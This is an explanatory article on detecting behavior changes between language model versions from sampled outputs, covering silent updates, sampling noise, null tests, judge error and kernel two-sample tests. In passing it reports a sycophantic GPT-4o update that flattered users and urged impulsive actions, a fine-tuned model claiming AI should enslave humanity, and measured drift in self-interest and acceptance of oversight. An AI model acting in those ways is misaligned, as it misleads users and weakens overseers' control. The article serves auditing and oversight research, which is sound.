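# Detecting behavioral change between model versions using only sampled outputs

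## What can change between two versions, and what can an outsider see?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models on their own servers, and the public uses them through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send a prompt and get a response. Customers rarely have a copy of the model. They have an endpoint, an address with a model's name on it, and the company can change what runs there. A researcher, business or regulator who wants to know whether the model still behaves as it did last month usually has to work it out from the responses.

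That would be easy if the same prompt always got the same response. It doesn't, because a model writes by drawing lots. It produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the probability of token i with logit z_i:

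P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token is drawn 62% of the time at T = 2, 73% at T = 1, and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. Even a very low temperature does not guarantee identical responses, because the logits vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests that a server handles in the same batch. An outsider also cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter (2026), a gateway to many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

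For each prompt, a model version has a response distribution, which is the probability of each possible response. The auditor sees only samples from this distribution. Two batches of samples from the same version will differ by chance, so every detection method has to distinguish real changes from this sampling noise, whose size is a matter for experiment.

### What a version consists of

A model's responses depend on its weights (the numbers set by training), but a version also includes the system prompt (instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message), the sampling settings and the serving software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by layer. At the model layer, a company may train the model further, distill it into another model or quantize it (store its weights at lower numerical precision to save money). The system layer includes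 the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, tools, the amount of computation per response and the routing of requests between models. At the surface layer, the chat page and the API can behave differently under one model name. Faults can also change the responses, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists compiler optimizations and requests that reach misconfigured servers among the possible causes.

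Training a model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code also asserted, in response to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. So even an auditor who knew exactly what the company had trained on would not know which prompts to try.

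Developers release some changes under a new model name and others under an existing one, sometimes with a public announcement. For example, OpenAI updated the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 without renaming it, and announced the update in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months under DeepSeek's identifier deepseek-chat. A name that can point to different versions over time is called an alias. A snapshot identifier, which often includes a date, is supposed to denote one fixed model. Abraham and Bucknall reserve the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects behavior without public disclosure. This can also happen under a snapshot identifier, because the identifier doesn't specify the system prompt or the classifiers around the model.

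### Three levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send prompts and read responses. In work on change detection, grey-box access adds token probabilities, which some endpoints return as logarithms for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. White-box access adds access to the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a response). Usage varies, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has the deployment's logs and system prompts.

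Token probabilities are very informative because one request returns several measured values, whereas a sampled token is a single draw. But Chauvin and colleagues (2025) got them from only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded, or 23%. Outsiders have white-box access even less often. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that an auditor with the weights can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model's workings and fine-tune it.

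Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any auditor should get at least black-box access. They concede that this access cannot reveal a developer's intentions or practices, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. They also argue that a black-box test does not depend on how the company built the system, so an auditor can run the same test before and after any change. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access might be suitable for evaluating a minor update to an existing model. This would require someone to decide first that the update is minor.

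### Detecting, measuring and describing

An auditor with two batches of responses can try to detect, measure or describe a change. Detecting a change means deciding whether both batches came from the same response distribution. Measuring it means estimating how large the difference is, and describing it means saying what differs, for instance that the new version refuses more medical questions. How easily a change can be detected is a poor guide to how much it matters. Moving the model to different chips may shift token probabilities detectably without altering anything a user would notice. An auditor may also miss a harmful response that matters a lot because it appears only once in ten thousand draws.

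Measurement needs a chosen behavior and a tolerance, the amount of difference that the auditor decides in advance to accept as no change. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, write B(M_t) for a behavior's measured value in version t and say that the behavior has shifted when

|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε_B

where ε_B is the tolerance. In their example, three successive versions of a medical assistant correctly recommend urgent help in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts. Why it happened is a further question, and Ciaperoni and colleagues complain that most of the literature stops at documenting what shifted.

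Detecting a change is a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. Suppose an auditor has asked an old version one borderline question enough times to know that it refuses 10% of the time. She asks the new version 20 times and gets 6 refusals, where she expected 2. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the probability of 6 or more refusals is 0.011. The p-value is not the probability that the version is unchanged, which also depends on how often versions change.

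To turn this into a rule, she might decide to report a change at 5 or more refusals. The false alarm rate is the probability that the rule reports a change when there is none, and its power is the probability that it reports a given change when that change is there. Both follow from the binomial distribution:

| True refusal rate of the new version | Chance of an alarm with 20 responses (5 or more refusals) | Chance of an alarm with 100 responses (16 or more refusals) |
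| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (no change) | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 17% | 43% |
| 30% | 76% | over 99.9% |

An outsider can easily detect a tripled refusal rate but will usually miss a rise from 10% to 15%, even with 100 responses. In practice, the outsider must also estimate the old version's rate, which adds noise and increases the number of responses needed.

Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the presumption is "no change", a small or careless audit will tend to clear the company. When a study finds no change, Kaplan asks how large a change it could have missed; when it finds one, Kaplan asks how much two runs of an unchanged model would have differed. An auditor can answer the second question with a null test, which measures the difference between two independent samples from the same version.

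### Changes that companies and users noticed late

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations before release "generally looked good" and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of candor. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and the next day began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Within a week, ChatGPT had served the old version, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and an earlier version again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect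 to be fairly subtle, which is a reason to doubt that a developer's label of "minor" can decide how much scrutiny an update gets.

The faults at Anthropic in the summer of 2025 were accidental and came from how it served its models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, a routing error on 5 August began to send about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English responses, and the other could exclude the most probable token when the model generated text. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from ordinary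 variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and deployed the routing fix on 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

An outsider would also have struggled to detect the error. When it affected 0.8% of requests, a sample of 100 independent requests had only a 55% chance of including a misrouted one, and a misrouted request might not produce a visibly bad response. Requests were also not independent, because follow-ups tended to go to the same server, so one auditor might have encountered the error repeatedly and another never.

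In spring 2026, Claude Code changed while the API was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the coding tool to a lower default for reasoning effort (4 March), a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning (26 March) and a system prompt line that capped the length of responses (16 April). An auditor sampling the API would have correctly found no change there, but would have missed the changes affecting Claude Code users.

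Outside researchers have detected a change in behavior under a single model name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. The language model Kimi K2 played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 prompts about conspiracies, mania and similar themes. GPT-5 graded each response for positive behaviors, such as pushing back, and negative ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. The endpoint showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive in mid-August 2025, but more positive than negative in early October. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had earlier compared GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023, but those were openly different snapshots.

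Fourteen conversations per test is a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues report no null test for this comparison. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the reversal is very large and GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds. GPT-4o's stable scores also count against a change in the grading. A plausible cause is an update to ChatGPT's default model, meant to improve its responses to people in distress, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October. OpenAI describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to the snapshot then in use in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues give no exact day for their October tests, so the match remains a guess, but if it is right, the change they found was an improvement.

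### What providers disclose

Cases like these become known when users complain or a company explains what happened. To see how often endpoints change without such reports, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes in their token probabilities. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details.

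In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models on disclosure, using 29 questions and relying only on public documents and ordinary API access. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. One rater did the scoring and a co-author audited it against the evidence, so small gaps between companies mean little. The counts on individual questions are more informative. All nine companies offer versioned identifiers and eight keep a changelog, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Abraham and Bucknall give both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in the behavior of existing versions. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

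Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results. None lets an outsider confirm that the model answering at the endpoint is the one that produced those results. Such a check is technically possible, at least for the model itself. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, so a customer can later check that it is identical to the one they tested.

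Without such a check, an outsider has to rely on sampling responses, and the providers' contracts hinder that too. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these restrictions could plausibly cover an audit.

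## How different do two samples from an unchanged model look?

Two samples from an unchanged model can differ enough to suggest that it has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave 27 mathematics problems twice to the same copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with published weights. It answered 19 correctly the first time and 15 the second. An auditor who drew the first sample in March and the second in April might have reported that the model was getting worse at mathematics. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs to know how large a gap chance alone produces.

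### Independent responses

In the simplest case, every response comes from a fresh, randomly chosen prompt. If a behavior occurs in a share p of responses and each of two samples holds n responses, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

For a refusal rate of 4% and 500 responses per sample, the standard error of the difference between two samples' refusal rates is 1.24 percentage points. About 95% of the differences between samples from an unchanged version fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 2.4 points. So 20 refusals in one sample and 31 in the other would be an ordinary result.

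Detecting a real change takes more responses than one might guess. For a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the number needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. A rise from 4% to 6% requires about 1,860 responses per version. With 500, the auditor would detect it only about 31% of the time. Because the difference enters as a square, halving it roughly quadruples the number of responses. Rare behaviors are expensive for this reason. In the later study of behavioral drift, Kaplan points out that published rates of misaligned responses in open models are often below 1%, and that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model.

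Half of the noise comes from the old version's sample, and the auditor can reduce that half by collecting a large baseline while the old version is still available. With 5,000 old responses and 500 new ones, the standard error in the 4% example falls from 1.24 to 0.92 points. A small baseline can also shift every comparison that uses it in the same direction. In a pilot for the inference study, Kaplan compared several modified models with a single sample from the original. The original happened to do poorly in that sample, which made all the modified models look better, and about half of the variance in their scores was common to all of them. Adding a second baseline sample cut the common part to 12%.

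### Shared prompts

An auditor usually has a limited prompt set and draws several responses per prompt from each version. Her estimate of the change between them has two sources of noise, besides any noise from scoring. Responses to the same prompt vary from draw to draw. A real change may also be large on some prompts and absent on others, so the estimate depends on which prompts she chose.

Let t² be the variance of the true change across prompts, and s² the average variance of single responses to one prompt. With m shared prompts and k responses to each from each version,

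Var(estimated change) = t²/m + 2s²/(mk)

For one prompt, the average of k responses has variance s²/k, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2s²/k. The true change also varies across prompts, with variance t². Averaging over m independently chosen prompts divides the sum of these variances by m, giving (t² + 2s²/k)/m. This is a special case of a formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Extra responses per prompt shrink only the 2s²/k term, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same limit for the score of a single model.

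Pairing means giving both versions the same prompts and analyzing the difference on each prompt. Some prompts bring out a behavior more readily than others, and subtraction removes the part of this variation that the two versions share. In one of Miller's examples, the prompt-level rates of two models are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. With no noise within prompts, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller says it falls by a third, but the inputs give 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.) Two versions of one model should usually be more alike than that, so pairing should reduce the variance more.

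Suppose one in ten prompts is refused 40% of the time, and the rest are never refused. The overall refusal rate is again 4%, but s² is 0.024, whereas p(1 − p) is 0.0384. An auditor draws 10 responses to each of 50 prompts from each version, and the model has not changed. If both samples use the same 50 prompts, including five that are sometimes refused, the standard error is 0.98 points, lower than the 1.24 from the simple formula. If each sample uses its own random set of 50 prompts, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the 2.4-point threshold would give a false alarm about one time in three.

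Now let the refusal rate on the sensitive prompts rise from 40% to 60%, so that the overall rate goes from 4% to 6%. Then t² is 0.0036 and s² is still 0.024. With 500 responses per version, the design matters a good deal:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt from each version | Standard error of the estimated change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 10 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 50 | 2.1 points |

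For 80% power, the auditor needs about 1,010 shared prompts with one response per version, compared with 1,860 when each version gets its own prompts. With only 50 prompts, she can't reach 80% power however many responses she draws per prompt, because the t²/m term alone leaves a standard error of 0.85 points.

That limit applies only if she wants to generalize to the population she drew the prompts from. If she asks only about these 50, the term t²/m drops out, and 19 responses per prompt from each version are enough. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls the narrower aim "benchmark accuracy" and the broader one "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second. The narrower question is enough for deciding whether anything has changed, since an unchanged version has t² = 0. Estimating how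 much users will notice requires the broader question. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore advises treating error bars based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. OpenAI's system cards use such error bars, with a warning that they can be too narrow.

### Why repeated responses are not independent evidence

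Pooling all mk responses from a version and applying the simple formula can give wrong results. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompt templates. Outcomes on the same problem were strongly related. Averaged over the models, about 80% of the problems had five passes or five failures.

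The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in single outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. When an auditor treats R responses to each prompt as independent, she understates the variance of a version's average score by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (R − 1)ρ

Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744. With five runs per problem, this gives a design effect of about 4, which implies that the pooled interval is half the correct width, and they measured almost exactly that. But when they treated the 99 problems as a fixed set, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it counted stable differences in difficulty between problems as noise. Pooling can therefore cause false alarms or hide a real change, depending on whether an audit treats its problems as a fixed set.

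Paraphrases and other related prompts cause the same problem. The reading test DROP asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. An audit with eight questions has eight independent units, however many responses it collects, so a common remedy is to resample whole groups. The auditor draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all of each one's paraphrases and responses, recalculates the change, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

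### How large the noise is in practice

Zhou and colleagues conclude that even unlimited repetition would narrow the error bars on their benchmark by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to find the opposite. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, noise from repeated draws usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over draws helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models that get about half right must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs is significant. Either pairing results by question or averaging over draws lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

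The results are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues studied the score of one model, where differences in question difficulty dominate, while Wang studied paired comparisons, which subtract most of those differences. In Wang's data, the closest case to a routine update is a pair of training runs from the same checkpoint. There, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from repeated draws. For two similar versions, repeating draws therefore reduces the error more than Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest. Wang's data all concern right and wrong answers, and refusals or flattery may behave differently. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 11% and 34% of the total variance in a creative task, listing uses for a plastic bottle, to repeated draws from one model on one prompt.

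An auditor can't infer s² from the overall rate either. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one, which asks about small tables of data, results were fairly consistent within each question but differed between questions. The other, about logical fallacies, showed the reverse pattern. Zhou and colleagues say that a pilot with two or three responses per prompt is enough to roughly estimate both components. One response per prompt is not enough to separate them.

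Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise. Suppose that, at the normal temperature, the probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false prompts. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between prompts triples. The auditor would also be testing different behavior from what users get. If a refusal depended on the first token alone, a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 40% would disappear at temperature zero.

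### Noise from the judge

Auditors usually have another language model judge whether a response is a refusal. In the inference study, Kaplan had Claude Sonnet 5 rate responses to 220 prompts from 1 to 7. Rating the same text again typically changed the score by 0.26 points for Qwen and 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rating a new response from the same model changed it by 0.94 points for Qwen and 1.17 for Llama. The judge accounted for only 8% to 12% of the variance of a paired comparison, so a better judge would have improved precision only slightly.

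In Messing's study of 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges contributed 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rating, and disagreement between judges over particular responses added 16.7%. Standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety and ideology applications. In simulations with human preference data, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt wording covered the true value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

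The studies disagree mostly because they estimated different things. Messing's figures concern the level of a rating. A strict judge lowers the ratings of both the old and new versions, so subtracting one rating from the other removes most of this effect. But this works only if the same judge scores both versions, and a judge accessed through an endpoint can change too. The auditor should therefore store all the responses and score both samples with the same judge at the same time.

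A fixed judge's errors cancel completely only when nothing has changed. If a judge correctly flags a fraction *a* of the true cases and wrongly flags a fraction *b* of the others, a true change of *d* in the rate will appear as (*a* − *b*)*d*. In the drift study, Kaplan's classifier flagged 77% of known harmful medical answers and none of the correct ones, so a real rise of 10 points would have appeared as 7.7. If the new version's style alters *a* or *b*, the audit can show a change in behavior that never happened. A null test will not reveal this, because both of its samples come from the same version.

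### Kaplan's null tests and known doses

Kaplan's drift study, from October 2026, combines these pieces to study changes in behavior. Its basic unit is a question about one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being shut down by its operator. Each question has six paraphrases, which Kaplan calls probes. Thirty questions (180 probes) test self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or influence beyond what its task needs. Another thirty test whether it accepts human oversight, and 35 single prompts from an existing benchmark test whether it refuses harmful requests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model sorts the responses into categories, one of which counts as aligned. When it scored 600 responses a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label.

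For the null test, Kaplan sampled every model configuration twice on every probe. Across 40 configurations, the two self-interest samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the signed differences averaged 0.6 points. The typical difference is roughly what the simple formula predicts. With 180 independent responses per sample, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points at an aligned rate of 95% and 3.8 points at 85%. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests. Chance should produce about 2 in 40, so the intervals were not too narrow.

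The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons, and the tested models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. The paraphrases mattered most when the change was large. The design effect was 3.0 for the largest drift but 0.9 for a comparison that found no drift, where treating the responses as independent would have done no harm. The variance formula predicts this pattern, because a change that varies between questions makes t² large.

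Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test would catch 80% of the time. It depends heavily on the starting point, as these ranges from comparisons with little or no drift show:

| Model | Starting aligned rate on self-interest | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | about 95% | 2.5–3.2 points | 5.2–5.7 points | 11–15 points |
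| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5–8.0 points | 8.6–8.7 points | 22–23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 63% | 8.3–10.8 points | 7.6–11.3 points | 20–21 points |

An auditor would need 50 to 140 questions to detect a 5-point drift in self-interest on the two noisier configurations. The harmful-request test is the weakest of the three, and an auditor using only 35 of its prompts could miss a fall in refusals from 80% to 65%.

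To check that the method also responds to real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The reference was the same model fine-tuned on correct answers only, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. The change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, was:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
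| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift at any dose up to 75%. With reasoning off, the drift in self-interest at the 25% dose was within the noise, though the test could have missed a drift of up to 9 points. But the same fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 8% of 240 new medical questions, while the reference gave none. Prompts on the topic of the training data were more sensitive to the change, but an outside auditor would rarely know the topic.

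Pooling different behaviors can also hide a drift. In a preliminary run, the self-interest score fell by about 18 points, but the overall score across seven dispositions fell by only 2.6, which was within the noise.

Kaplan tested two small models that had been deliberately fine-tuned, with only one training run for most doses, so the sizes of change that were detectable may not carry over to a commercial update. An outside auditor would also lack the matched reference. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points on Llama and by 31 on Qwen with reasoning off. An auditor comparing only the old and new versions could detect such a drop but would not know whether harmful training data had caused it.

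## How does a two-sample test compare whole responses?

In a two-sample test on the text itself, an auditor collects a batch of responses from each version and tests whether both batches came from the same distribution, whatever the responses are about. The auditor doesn't have to choose a disposition, write questions about it or classify the responses, which tests like Kaplan's require.

The simplest way is to count how often each response occurs in each batch. This works when few responses are possible, and *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare how often an AI agent picks each of several tools. Long responses, however, almost never repeat. Even if a model's most likely token had a probability of 0.8 at every step, the 50-token response made of those tokens would appear only about once in 70,000 draws. An auditor with 250 responses from each version would probably have 500 different texts,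 whether or not the model had changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested for exact matches among 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages. At a 5% significance level, the test detected modified models only 4% to 5% of the time, about as often as it would flag an unchanged model by chance.

### Turning similarity into a distance

A better test gives credit for partial resemblance. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues developed into a two-sample test in 2012. It starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two responses are. Let y and y′ be independent responses from the old version, and z and z′ independent responses from the new one. Then

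MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over all possible draws. If the versions are identical, the three averages are equal and cancel out. If they differ in a way the kernel registers, responses resemble others from their own version more than those from the other version, and the result is positive. Gao and colleagues call this squared distance the MMD, while most writers, including those of *AgentProv*, keep the name for its square root.

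Suppose a prompt allows only the responses "yes" and "no". The old version answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.6. The exact-match kernel gives a pair of identical responses a score of 1 and any other pair 0, so each average is the probability of a match:

- Two old responses match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two new responses match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
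- An old and a new response match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The squared distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. With this kernel, it always equals the sum of the squared differences in probability, here 0.2² for "yes" plus 0.2² for "no".

An auditor doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate the averages from the n responses in each batch:

estimate = [Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) + Σ_{i≠j} k(z_i, z_j)] / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(y_i, z_j) / n²

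The condition i ≠ j excludes pairing a response with itself. Such a pair always matches, so including it would make each batch look more uniform than the version that produced it. If the auditor gets 8 "yes" responses out of 10 from the old version and 6 out of 10 from the new one, the estimate is −0.009. An estimate of a squared distance can be negative even though the distance itself can't, and here it means that the batches differ by no more than expected by chance. With 80 and 60 "yes" responses out of 100 each, the estimate is 0.072, close to the true value.

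With several prompts, Gao and colleagues compare only responses to the same prompt and score every other pair as zero. Otherwise, large differences between topics would hide small differences between versions.

### What the kernel counts as similar

The exact-match kernel can in principle detect any change, because its distance is zero only if the two response distributions are identical. The all-substrings kernel has the same property and also recognizes partial overlap, because it scores two texts by the token sequences they share. But it is slow to compute, so Gao and colleagues cut the number of simulations from 100 to 20 when they tested it.

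They got the best results from a much cruder measure, the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital was Paris" match at three of four positions, if each word is one token. Because the kernel is a sum over positions, the squared distance is too. Each position contributes the sum of the squared differences between the two versions' token frequencies, calculated as in the "yes" and "no" example. Shifts that are too small to notice at any one position can therefore add up to a noticeable difference over 50 positions.

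Some changes leave all these frequencies the same. For example, the old version might write "red car" or "blue bus", and the new one "red bus" or "blue car", each with probability one half. Each word is as common at its position as before, so the Hamming distance is zero, even though the two versions never produce the same response.

The Hamming kernel can also exaggerate a trivial change, because one extra character at the start shifts every character after it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared a local copy of Mistral 7B with the same model on Hugging Face's inference service, and the Hamming test reported a difference every time. The service was dropping the space at the beginning of each response, which was a real difference but not one any user would care about. After the researchers restored the space, the test reported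 a difference in only 21% of trials.

Gao and colleagues tested a kernel that should cope better with such shifts. It uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It was much weaker, with 14% to 16% power against modified versions of Llama-3 8B, probably because their formula, exp(−distance), gives two texts five edits apart a similarity of less than 1%. In practice, the kernel is close to exact matching.

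### The permutation test

An estimated distance of 0.072 means little until the auditor knows what values an unchanged version would produce. She can find out from the responses she already has:

1. Compute the squared distance between the old and new batches.
2. For each prompt, mix the old and new responses together and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two shuffled groups.
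4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for instance 1,000.
5. Count the shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the real distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. Reporting a change only when the p-value is 0.05 or less therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, for any kernel and batch size. A badly chosen kernel makes the test more likely to miss a real change.

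The argument assumes that the responses are independent. In 2024, the hosting company Fireworks AI disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses an earlier response when a new prompt is close enough to an old one. Copies would then cluster in one batch, and shuffling would spread them across both batches, making chance differences look smaller than they are.

For most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of batches from the original model instead of shuffling. They could do this because they had up to 15,000 stored responses per prompt. An auditor usually can't do this once the old version has disappeared from its endpoint, but in a smaller check with two models, the permutation test had similar power.

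### Which changes the Hamming test has caught

Gao and colleagues gave five open models the first 100 or so characters of Wikipedia passages to continue. Each test used 25 passages in five languages and an average of 10 responses per passage, or about 250 responses from each version. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 and limited each response to 50 tokens. The reference was the model at full 32-bit precision. The modified versions were quantized to 16, 8 or 4 bits, or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognize its own text. The researchers ran 100 simulated tests for each combination and repeated everything with ten sets of passages.

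The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the modifications. When both batches came from the same full-precision model, it raised an alarm 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But its power varied enormously from model to model. It also depended on whether the kernel compared tokens or single characters, as this table of detection rates shows:

| Model | 8-bit: tokens / characters | 4-bit: tokens / characters | Watermark: tokens / characters |
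| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% / 30% | 93% / 38% | 100% / 62% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8% / 7% | 100% / 100% | 62% / 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% / 15% | 89% / 44% | 72% / 23% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 57% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 26% |

The character figures are more realistic for an outsider, because endpoints often return plain text, and models with different tokenizers can't be compared token by token. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of power to the much larger number of possible texts. Misalignment probably adds to it, since replacing a short word with a long one shifts every later character. More responses can make up for this loss. Using 50 per prompt instead of 10 raised the character-level test's power to detect the 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%.

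Some of the 4-bit results may be less impressive than they look. On a separate set of coding problems, the 4-bit versions of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B solved none, and the Llama-3.1 version produced nonsense such as a word followed by a row of exclamation marks. Any test should detect a model that broken. If the fault also affected the Wikipedia responses, the 100% in the table is little evidence of how the test would perform on well-made 4-bit models.

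The Hamming test had difficulty distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision, even with 100 responses per prompt. Exact-match tests did better on this comparison when samples were large, although they did badly elsewhere. The sampling method may explain this. Gao and colleagues sampled with replacement from stored responses, with 15,000 per prompt for the full-precision model and 5,000 for the others. On average, a batch of 100 from the smaller pool repeats a stored response about once, compared with about once in every three batches from the larger pool. An exact-match test could have detected these repeats instead of any effect of precision.

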